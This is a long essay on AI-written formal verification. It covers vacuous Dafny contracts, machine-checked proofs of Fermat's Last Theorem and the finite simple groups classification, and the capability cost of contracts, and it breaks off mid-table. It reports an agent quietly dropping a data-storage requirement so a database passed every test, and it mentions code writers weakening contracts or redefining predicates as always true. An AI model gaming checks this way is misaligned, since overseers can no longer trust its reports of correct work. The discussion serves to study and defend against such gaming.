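Contracts can fit together and still mean very little. If every function guarantees almost nothing and no caller needs more, all the checks succeed.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Verified but Vacuous*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating Dafny code and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 outputs, but 94.7% of the accepted outputs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

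The prompt probably explains most of this. Its example showed a method with some test cases but no postcondition. Dafny assumes during the proof that these test cases pass, and checks them only when the program runs. It still proved that the programs would stop and wouldn't read outside an array, but not that they would return the right answer. The model followed the example, so the result doesn't show that it couldn't write postconditions. The result also doesn't show that the code was bad, since 93% of the outputs passed HumanEval's standard tests. But somebody could wrongly read "99.1% verified" as meaning that 99.1% of the programs were correct.

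The 1.9% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the test behind it only checks whether a postcondition names a function or predicate from a separate specification. For a function that doubles a number, a contract guaranteeing that the result equals 2 × x is a complete description, but it fails the test. A missing reference therefore doesn't prove that a contract is vacuous. The test can also err the other way, since a postcondition that names a predicate defined as always true would pass. The 94.7% without any postcondition is stronger evidence of vacuity, because those contracts allow a function to return anything of the right type.

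Vempaty and colleagues give a simple example of a contract that passes the test but is still vacuous. The task is to return the maximum of a list:

```
maximum(nums)
  requires  nums has at least one entry
  ensures   result is at least 0
  changes   nothing

    return 0
```

In their version, the postcondition refers to a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, which sounds reassuring but accepts any number that isn't negative. For the list [5, 3, 7] the function returns 0, and the verifier accepts it. The contract is also too strong in one way, since it would reject a correct function given the list [-5, -3]. Here is what some other postconditions would allow for [5, 3, 7]:

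| Postcondition | A wrong answer it allows |
|---|---|
| None | Any number except 7 |
| Result is at least 0 | 0 |
| Result is at least as large as every entry | 100 |
| Result is one of the entries | 3 |
| Result is one of the entries, and at least as large as every entry | None |

The third and fourth postconditions look sensible in a quick review, but they are true of every correct program. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal specification, has also observed that AI systems often write trivial properties.

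Requiring a reference to a separate specification removes some empty contracts but not all. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that enforces this requirement and tested it on two sets of Rust problems. Of the programs in which every component was verified, 124 out of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set, and 229 out of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on the other. Weak contracts are one possible cause, but some failures may have come from the translation into Rust or mistakes in the tests.

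Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that had passed the hidden tests, only 41% also passed a stricter evaluation, which included checks of the precondition and postcondition themselves. So even when the code works, its contract may be wrong or too weak. That matters for later reviews, because somebody who rewrites the code will have only the contract to check it against.

A contract can also describe the right answer but omit something else the user needs. Breen and colleagues ran AxDafny's verified solutions to easy and medium contest problems against the original contest tests. Of 127 solutions, 38 passed and 89 used too much time or memory. None gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from converting Dafny code to Python, but the contracts also placed no limit on running time.

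### Tests for vacuous contracts

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) identifies the difficulty of judging specifications as the bottleneck for AI systems that write code and contracts together. Several tests can help, but each misses some bad contracts.

One way to check a postcondition is to run it on answers known to be right or wrong. For [5, 3, 7], it should accept 7 and reject 0, which is enough to expose the flaw in the contract above. The result depends on which wrong answers the tester tries. If the tester tries only 0 and 3, the postcondition "at least as large as every entry" rejects both and passes the test, although it would also accept 100. The tester also has to know the right answers, and some postconditions can't be run as code because they refer to infinitely many values.

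Mutation testing alters the code instead, as Fonseca and colleagues did with IronFleet. A tool might, for example, change the last line of a correct `maximum` from `return best` to `return best + 1` and check whether the verifier still accepts it. But a verifier may reject an altered program only because the change broke a loop invariant, which can make a weak contract look strong. Altering the code also will not reveal a requirement missing from both the code and the contract, such as a user's wish that an empty list return 0.

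Having a separate person or AI system write the contract prevents whoever writes the code from weakening the contract until the code passes. Breen and colleagues' system protects supplied contracts by rejecting any solution that omits an original clause or makes Dafny assume something without proof. A second model then looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true.

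A separate author can still make mistakes. In CLEVER, 48 of the 80 flawed specifications expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common error was writing "and" where "if" was needed. For `maximum`, the right specification might be "if the list has an entry, the result is the largest entry". With "and", it becomes "the list has an entry, and the result is the largest entry". That is false for an empty list whatever the function returns, so no program can satisfy it.

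Attempts to prove code correct expose an impossible specification like this one, but they often miss one that is too weak. Sosso and colleagues found that proof attempts revealed only about half of CLEVER's flawed specifications. For most of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. Another group's automatic tests of the specifications had flagged only 18 of the 161 problems. Comparing each specification with a second one, independently written from the same description, exposed most of the errors.

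Such comparisons can mistakenly treat different specifications as equivalent. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if the same programs satisfy both. Two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore count as equivalent even when they describe different things, and this happened twice. Requiring a working program for each specification would prevent this. Function Contracts and Beyond describes a similar safeguard for libraries, in which Accord must construct a sequence of calls that uses every function and show that all the conditions along the way can hold. This rules out contracts that nobody could use, but not ones that guarantee too little.

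For 13 other problems in CLEVER, the agents' specifications never matched the human-written one, but both were reasonable readings of the description. Most disagreements were about inputs at the edge of what the description covers. Testing the contract can't settle them, so somebody has to ask the user.

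## What people still had to read in the largest machine-checked projects

In 2026 AI systems wrote several machine-checked works that are far too long for anyone to read. These works test the idea that people can read a specification and leave the rest to a verifier.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that programmers could ignore AI-written code that came with a proof, just as they ignore the machine code that a compiler produces, and he expects this to become normal. If an AI system writes nonsense while searching for the proof, the proof checker will reject it. The obstacle has been the amount of work that proofs take. By 2009, proving the seL4 operating-system kernel correct had taken 20 person-years, or about half a day for each line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to take over most of that work. People would then have to decide whether the proved properties are the ones they care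 about.

De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, also expects specification to become the core of engineering. He created Lean, so he has a stake in the outcome. He suggests that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as a specification. For the earlier `lookup` function, this could be a loop that compares v with every entry in the list. An AI system would then write a faster version and prove that the two always give the same answer. De Moura adds that verified components combine into a system correct by construction, though the earlier example of two components leaking a secret shows that this isn't true of every property.

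One of de Moura's examples in February 2026 was a 25,000-line proof of the Prime Number Theorem. By October, some AI-written proofs were more than a thousand times as long.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify. Anthropic reports that the agents worked for 11 days and generated about six billion tokens. They produced 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, with about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

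According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They also made occasional comments about priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a certain theorem soon. Written as a contract, the goal is:

```
fermat_last_theorem
  requires  n, a, b and c are whole numbers
            n is at least 3, and a, b and c are greater than 0
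  ensures   a^n + b^n is not equal to c^n
```

Some earlier attempts failed. The agents made progress at first, but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues designed for large groups of people and AI agents (*Prove2Me*, 2026).

Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement in one file and its proof in another. Nobody can edit a statement after publishing it. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so an agent can use a statement before anyone has proved it. An agent can therefore prove that a hard theorem follows from several simpler lemmas and publish those lemmas as new problems. Other agents can prove each lemma without downloading the theorem that needs it. Once every lemma has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

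Prove2Me keeps all the statements in a dependency graph, which agents used to decide what to prove next. Keeping statements and proofs in separate files also saves computing time. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one proof makes Lean recompile everything that depends on it, even if the statement stays the same. On Prove2Me, a proof depends only on the statements of its lemmas, so the file structure enforces local review.

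Anthropic credits the switch to Prove2Me for the success, but this wasn't a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues say that in their own case studies, they can't separate the platform's effect from that of better models.

### Why a wrong lemma can't corrupt the theorem

As with the contract of `abs` in the temperature program, an error in one of the 29,500 intermediate statements can't make the final claim false, so people didn't need to review them. Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Since n² + n equals n × (n + 1), one agent proves the goal from a lemma about products, and another agent has to prove the lemma. Here are four lemmas that the first agent might write:

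| Lemma | Can anyone prove it? | Is it enough for the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| The product of two consecutive whole numbers is even | Yes | Yes |
| The product of any two whole numbers is even | No, because 1 × 3 = 3 | Yes |
| The product of two consecutive whole numbers is a whole number | Yes | No |
| The product of two whole numbers is even if their sum is odd | Yes | Yes |

With the second or third lemma, one of the two proofs fails and the goal remains unproved. With the fourth, both proofs succeed and the goal is true, although a textbook would use a different lemma.

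False lemmas waste time, so the agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone worked on them. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by working through a case that the reviewer had only argued about. In a different project on Prove2Me, one agent built on a lemma, a second agent disproved it, and the first agent added the missing condition.

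The same reasoning covers definitions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a badly chosen definition of a modular form, one of the advanced concepts in the proof, can't change what the theorem means. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare some of the intermediate results with the papers they came from. Some of the Lean versions covered only the special cases that the proof needs, and others used different definitions. None of these differences established a mathematical error.

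Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the intended claim. Even if as few of the lemmas in this proof were faithful, the final theorem would be just as certain.

Local checks, however, could miss circular reasoning. If two lemmas' proofs each used the other lemma, Lean would accept both proofs separately although neither lemma had been established. The circular arguments about components described earlier can work by induction over time steps, but ordinary theorems have no time steps. Claude's plan for checking the finished proof included a test that the graph had no cycles. When the platform first marked the theorem as proved, Claude told the team not to call it formalized until an independent check had passed.

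That check had several stages:

1. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
2. They built everything as a single Lean project. This build fails if a `sorry` remains or if the theorem depends on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It also derives Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from the version that Claude proved.
3. A program called comparator confirmed that the proved statement was identical to one in a reference file that imports only Mathlib. This rules out a theorem that has the right name but a weaker meaning. The program also ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks each step.
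4. nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in Rust, also accepted the proof.

A reader still has to trust the kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false proof. A second kernel reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to pass both. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels and invites anyone to submit another.

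Xena also warns that a claim to have checked an AI-written proof in Lean means little until someone has run tests on the code. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them (roughly 325) with some Lean code. By mid-November nobody had systematically run those tests. Somebody still has to compare the formal statements in those 325 or so papers with the claims in the text, however long the proofs are.

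### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists every one. The list consists of a few infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

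In October 2026, Axiom Math published a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, with 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) says that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. People were more involved than in the Fermat proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credit 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics, and say that the agents received an initial blueprint. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

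The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups (CFSG) takes more reading than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because readers also need the definitions of all the groups on the list. Scientific American (2015) called the theorem itself quite simple, in contrast to its proof. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gave a short statement in Lean years before anyone had a formal proof, with separate definitions of the families and the sporadic groups. It defined most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of generators and the equations they satisfy.

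Lean's kernel checked every logical step of Axiom's proof, but it can't check whether a definition describes the intended group. Some wrong definitions would still make the proof fail. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If someone mistyped the definition of a sporadic group and described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof would fail.

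The dangerous mistakes are definitions that weaken the theorem. If the definition of one family accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial. The theorem would also be weaker if the definition of "simple" left out some simple groups. People therefore have to read the definitions for both errors. They could also ask for proofs of known facts about each group, such as its size, though one participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought that the sporadic groups would be easy to define but that proving anything about them would be much harder.

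The project also found errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, which are the mathematical equivalent of missing preconditions. Axiom also counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. According to 虎嗅网, a 1986 argument by Walter relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

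*The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) points out that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. In contract terms, the module's body had a bug but its guarantee held, so the parts of the classification that used only the theorem's statement didn't need to change.

Another attempt did need people to settle some questions about definitions. A team at Tsinghua University has formalized four of the important theorems behind the classification, in more than 994,000 lines. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes how the system stops for human judgment when it finds something doubtful. The work also resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources. The network for one theorem has 30,298 declarations and 186,187 dependencies, which is only about six per declaration despite the proof's size.

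### Compiled code from 123 libraries

The third project dealt with ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project.

OSS-Fuzz already had fuzz tests for these libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small piece of code that takes arbitrary data and passes it to the library. A fuzzer can only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. At a million inputs a second, trying every possible 8-byte input would take more than 500,000 years. The project automatically turned the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved them for all permitted inputs. Based on the description in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239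 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the contract for each entry point is roughly:

```
entry_point(input)
  requires  input is smaller than 64 megabytes
  ensures   the program exits normally, with no crash,
            memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) and are written in the language of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

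To learn what the proofs establish, a reader can skip almost all of those 180 million lines. They need to read the 239 entry points, about two per library, and understand the general definition of a normal exit. They also have to trust Rocq, the model of the computer, and the program that turns tests into specifications. The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, running in a simplified model of Linux.

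Working on compiled code removes the compiler from the trusted base, because a compiler mistake would appear in the instructions Claude had to prove safe. But the result covers only those instructions. Most laptops and phones use other types of processor, so they run different instructions compiled from the same source code.

The specification also leaves a lot out. An XML library that silently dropped every second entry in a file could meet it, unless an assertion in the original test checked for this. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs of this kind, which break the implicit rules for how software should work but rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The proofs also cover only the code that the tests reach. If another program calls the library in a way no test does, the proofs may not apply to that call.

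### Reading in proportion to the claims

| Project | Lines of proof | What a person has to read | What else has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | A statement of a few lines | Lean's kernel and axioms |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | A short statement, and the definitions of the groups it lists | Lean's kernel and axioms |
| 123 libraries | About 180 million | 239 entry points, and the definition of a normal exit | Rocq, the conversion of tests into specifications, and the model of the processor and Linux |

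In each project, how much people must read depends on how much the final claim says and what it relies on, not on the length of the proof. This strongly supports Kleppmann and de Moura, and the most optimistic view of contracts.

But these projects had unusually convenient specifications. Fermat stated his theorem around 1637, mathematicians had already agreed on the list of simple groups, and programmers had already written the fuzz tests. Claude also proved that the zlib code in Linux follows RFC 1950, a published standard for compressed data. Most software has no such document. The specification of a payroll program, for example, has to grow with every new tax rule, type of leave and payment method. Meyer (*AI for software engineering*, 2025) considers specifying goals one of the hardest parts of the field and counts writing AI prompts as a form of it.

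AI systems can help write specifications, but people still have to check them. The company Succinct used Claude to verify a cryptographic protocol meant to stop a dishonest participant from passing off a false claim as true. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude's definition of the dishonest participant was too weak because it left out information that a real attacker would have. Unlike a bad definition inside the Fermat proof, this one was part of the final claim, so a proof based on it would cover fewer attacks than it appeared to. Succinct now recommends that people write the trusted base by hand and use AI only for the proofs.

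Prove2Me makes the checking easier by having an AI agent that hasn't seen the original source translate each important Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics. A person then compares the translations with the source and has to confirm each statement individually. This could help people who don't know Lean. However, English translations didn't significantly improve accuracy in the earlier experiment on temporal logic, so somebody should test how many errors people catch this way.

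### People who want more than the final result

Someone who wants to use the intermediate results has much more to read. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The Lean version is meant to let people and AI agents use its definitions and theorems in new proofs. Every theorem that somebody may want to use is therefore a final claim, and the amount to check grows with the library. If a theorem in Lean differs from the one in the original, Lean will still check later proofs correctly, but people may misunderstand what those proofs show. Axiom linked each declaration to the matching passage in the original, so a reader can compare them one at a time.

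The Fermat proof is less suitable for this. Its documentation warns against citing its versions of famous theorems as the general results, and Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Still, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, said the proof shows that AI-written formalizations are now robust enough to build on.

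The proof is also hard to maintain. In Claude's own assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Updating to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. AI agents could probably make such repairs, and Lean would catch their mistakes. A person making them, or trying to learn from the proof, would need clear statements and explanations inside it. Mathlib requires contributors who use AI to understand everything it wrote for them, and Claude concluded that the proof would also fail most of the library's mechanical entry rules.

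## What contract-annotated, modular output costs in capability

The Fermat agents generated about six billion tokens to prove one theorem, which would be far too expensive for most programs. Requiring AI systems to produce reviewable work can also make the work itself worse. Together, these losses are the capability cost, which has four parts that people can measure:

- tasks the system completes without the requirement but not with it
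- extra tokens, money and time on tasks it completes either way
- results that run more slowly or cover fewer cases
- designs that the requirement rules out because they cross module boundaries

How much capability is lost also depends on what people ask for. They can ask for modular code without contracts, or for contracts without proofs, and requiring proofs has usually reduced capability the most.

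### Dividing the work into modules

Suppose a program needs both the smallest and the largest of a million numbers. If one module finds the smallest and another finds the largest, they make 1,999,998 comparisons in total. A single function can instead take the numbers in pairs, compare the two in each pair, then compare the smaller with the smallest so far and the larger with the largest so far. This takes 1,499,998 comparisons, a quarter fewer.

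Neither module could use this method alone. But an AI system that is free to move the module boundaries could write one module that returns both numbers. Speed therefore suffers only if somebody fixes the boundaries too early. Parnas's rotation module had the same problem because its contract ruled out a version that would have made sorting unnecessary.

The experiments on AI systems described earlier changed other things besides the division into modules. In VeruSAGE-Bench, proofs cost almost four times as much when Claude Opus 4.5 had to find the lemmas itself. A good division therefore helps, but finding one can be expensive.

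In the sepsis experiment, much of the gap between teams and single agents closed when one agent became responsible for the whole, so the main problem was probably divided responsibility. One agent can write modular code and still test the complete program. This suggests modularity alone doesn't reduce capability much, but neither experiment measures this effect.

### Writing contracts without proofs

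In *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?*, Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) measured how ordinary test scores change when models focus more on preconditions. Their test, PACT, uses two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A program has to give the right answer for valid inputs and raise an error for inputs that break a precondition. For example, a function that looks for duplicates in a list of whole numbers should reject ['2', 2] because '2' is text.

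In the first condition, the prompt described the preconditions in English. In the second, it also gave an example input that violated each one. The table shows the change from the first condition to the second for four small open models.

| Model | HumanEval+, ordinary tests passed | HumanEval+, preconditions enforced | MBPP+, ordinary tests passed | MBPP+, preconditions enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
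| Gemma 3 | 84.4% to 82.9% | 24.9% to 91.0% | 78.6% to 78.6% | 58.0% to 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 73.8% to 71.8% | 44.1% to 79.3% | 62.5% to 60.2% | 64.2% to 86.7% |
| Qwen3 | 78.9% to 77.8% | 28.0% to 87.8% | 72.4% to 72.6% | 70.9% to 94.9% |
| Phi-4 | 72.2% to 67.1% | 52.9% to 69.5% | 64.9% to 63.8% | 67.3% to 74.9% |

The models enforced many more preconditions, but their ordinary scores fell by 1 to 5 points on HumanEval+ and by an average of 2 points or less on MBPP+. Lim and colleagues conclude that enforcing contracts and producing correct answers trade off against each other, because the model has to handle two goals at once.

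That conclusion is too broad for these results. Both prompts described the preconditions, so the experiment didn't compare contracts with no contracts. Stronger models might also lose less. PACT requires every function to test its own inputs, which is the defensive programming that Meyer argued against. A contract that only states the precondition and leaves the caller to meet it adds no code that could go wrong.

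Vempaty and colleagues found a larger difference among the Dafny programs in their audit of vacuous certificates. Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one:

| Benchmark | With a postcondition | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.2% of 86 | 94.2% of 1,539 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 59.6% of 213 | 66.1% of 1,995 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.2% of 1,032 | 62.6% of 8,416 |

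However, the model chose when to write postconditions, and it wrote them about twice as often on the hardest benchmark as on HumanEval. If it also wrote them more often on the harder problems within each benchmark, the programs with postconditions would have failed more often even without them. Vempaty and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gap to writing contracts.

They also compared their own system, which writes Dafny contracts and proofs and then translates the code into Rust, with the same model writing Rust directly. They report that the pass rates differed by 3 to 5 percentage points, but not which was higher. The gap wouldn't isolate the effect of verification anyway, because the two setups differ in so many other ways.

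### Adding machine-checked proofs

The cost of proofs looked enormous in early 2026. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 programming contest problems, each with a description, a contract, a Rust program and a proof that Verus accepts. They then tested ten models on each part of the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.51% |
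| Write the contract from the description | 57.16% |
| Prove a supplied program against a supplied contract | 13.82% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.76% |

Going by these figures, asking for a contract and a proof would lose more than 90% of the tasks. The final rate is close to 7.7%, the product of the other three rates, which is what we would expect if they were independent. By the same arithmetic, a model that could prove everything would reach about 56%, and contracts would then be the main obstacle.

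Three published results for the whole process cover only the benchmark's problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. GPT-5.5 completed 5.51%, and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 1.88%. Vempaty and colleagues' system, built around Opus 4.7, completed 7.79% (535 of 6,870 attempts).

These rates don't show which system is best, because the systems could make such different numbers of model calls per problem. The two models each had one attempt per problem. The system by Vempaty and colleagues divides the work among seven agents, which can repair a program each time Dafny rejects it, so one attempt may involve many calls to the model. It also made ten attempts per problem, although averaging over them doesn't raise the score. The fourfold difference between the two results with Opus 4.7 suggests that feedback helps a lot, but the test procedures also differed.

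By October 2026, proofs were no longer the obstacle. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) translated the contracts and programs from a slightly earlier version of the benchmark into Lean. The translation produced 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem. Agents could submit a proof up to 40 times and experiment freely in between, but 71% of the proofs passed on the first submission.

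The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The most expensive cost $5.67, and the whole run cost $1,792. For a short function that reverses the digits of a number, Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes. The switch to Lean probably doesn't explain most of the improvement over GPT-5.5, because when Serbanuta and colleagues tried the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, Opus 5.5 by itself failed on only one.

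Smaller models had improved too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium reasoning effort for about 50 cents each. Higher effort mostly raised the price. In another run, the inexpensive GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 then attempted the ones it failed to prove. This cut the recorded cost by 64%, though the median proof took 32 minutes.

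The agents earned the perfect score on programs that were already correct, using contracts that experts had reviewed, so the score isn't evidence about the 57% rate for writing contracts. The benchmark also contains only problems that somebody had managed to verify. When its creators' AI agent hadn't verified a problem after 20 minutes, a human expert helped or took over, and the creators discarded the problem if another 20 minutes weren't enough.

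They also left out tasks that need floating-point arithmetic, priority queues or binary search trees, because Verus supports only part of Rust. Even the temperature program would be excluded if it stored readings as floating-point numbers. Requiring proofs therefore narrows the range of tasks, and a success rate on the remaining problems doesn't measure that loss. The choice of verifier also matters. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) quotes success rates for verified code of 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, although each language had its own set of tasks.

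Telling an agent to use a verifier doesn't help if the agent proves the wrong things. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, danluu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust implementation of the compression format Zstd under 26 prompts. Some named a formal tool such as Lean or Verus, others named a testing method, and one added no instructions. danluu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted a run as a success only if the program passed every hidden test.

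The prompt with no added instructions did well above average. Agents told to use formal methods mostly proved irrelevant properties, and a smaller trial with an email protocol gave similar results. So asking for proofs can use up effort without making the code more correct. By contrast, the systems that did well on VeriContest had a precise contract to prove.

### Solving first and making the work checkable afterward

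Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found a related loss of capability outside programming. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, they trained a small model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and a larger one to write correct solutions that the small model would accept. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the larger model's solutions. But the larger model solved fewer problems than when they trained it only to be correct, a loss they called the legibility tax.

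One way to avoid this loss of capability is to let a system first solve the problem by any method, then have the same system or another one rewrite the solution in a form that people or verifiers can check. The rewrite might fail, but attempting it can't make the original solution worse.

Serbanuta and colleagues worked this way, using agents to write proofs for programs that the contest sites had already accepted and the agents couldn't change. However much money and time the proofs took, they didn't reduce the number of correct answers. The same approach should work for contracts, unless the original code is so tangled that nobody can describe its parts separately. For 27 of the 1,007 problems, the researchers had to rewrite part of the code or the contract before their tools could translate it. Larger programs would probably need more rewriting.

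### How interfaces and proofs can improve performance

Contracts can also make AI systems faster. Once somebody has written the three contracts in the temperature program, three agents can write the functions at the same time. If the contracts take one hour in total and each function takes two, three agents finish in three hours, while a single agent would need seven. The Fermat agents worked in parallel this way.

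The gain depends on how good the contracts are. If the agent writing `worst_error` finds that the contract for `abs` is too weak, either it or the agent writing `abs` has to wait or redo work. Agents that work separately may also duplicate each other's work, as the many repeated statements in the Fermat proof suggest.

De Moura argues that proofs also let AI systems attempt optimizations that engineers would consider too risky. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how this worked with lean-zip, the verified compression library. AI agents repeatedly changed the code to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change, so nobody had to read each new version in detail. If a change broke the guarantee that decompression returns the original data, the agents had to repair the code or the proof before they could keep the change.

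In one test, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory. Verified code can therefore be competitive, but the test doesn't show that the proof made it faster, because nobody reported how fast the same agents could have made it with ordinary tests instead.

In another of Lorica's examples, a coding agent made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data, and the result still passed every test. A contract guaranteeing that saved data survives a restart would have ruled this out, but only if someone had thought to write it.

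Category Labs, the company behind the Monad blockchain, reports a similar benefit in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*. The company says formal verification exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed and revealed ways to make the system faster. To prove code correct, people or AI systems must work out exactly what it depends on, and some of those dependencies may be unnecessary.

### AI reviewers that read code without contracts

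A company could avoid any loss of capability by letting AI systems write code without required contracts or modular structure and having other AI systems review it. Wang and colleagues describe this approach at Anthropic, where Claude reviews and corrects most changes at least once before a person looks at them. The team also relies on being able to undo mistakes quickly, which is easier for a coding tool than for a bank transfer or a rocket.

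An experiment that Anthropic published in December 2026 tested how well such reviewers find logic bugs, which break a program's implicit rules. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers used 21 known bugs, nine from the database SQLite and the rest from image and compression libraries. They gave the model the code from before each fix and counted a bug as found if the model could supply an input that made the old and corrected versions behave differently.

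Claude Mythos 5 tried code review, informal proof, fuzzing and symbolic execution. In code review, an agent reads the code and looks for mistakes. An informal proof is an argument, unchecked by any verifier, that the code is correct. Symbolic execution analyses a program using symbols in place of particular inputs. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to obey.

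| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Without the rules, even the best method, ordinary code review, missed 10 of the 21 bugs. But AI reviewers are improving quickly. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

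The improvement in the last column is good evidence for written contracts. The rule in each trial is like a clause of a contract, and one such clause nearly doubled the number of bugs found by code review. The model benefited without a formal proof. If contracts help AI reviewers this much, contracts could be worthwhile even when people never read them.

However, the experiment probably overstates the benefit. The researchers supplied exactly the rule that the code broke, which narrowed the model's search. A real contract for SQLite would have thousands of clauses, and the code would satisfy most of them. The model could also submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, so the scores don't measure how many false alarms a reviewer would have to sort through.

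### An illustrative break-even calculation

Contracts are worth requiring if the review time they save outweighs the loss in performance. The prices and times below are invented to show how the comparison works.

Suppose a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour. Writing the contracts and proofs for each change adds $5 in computing, which equals 3 minutes of the reviewer's pay. If the requirement makes the AI system fail at a change it would otherwise have completed, a person spends 4 hours, or 240 minutes, doing it by hand. If d is the fall in the share of changes completed, contracts pay for themselves when

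minutes of review saved per change > 3 + 240 × d

The table applies this formula to differences of the size reported above, although most of them aren't clean measurements of what contracts cost.

| Fall in changes completed | Where a difference of this size appeared | Review time that contracts must save per change |
|---|---|---|
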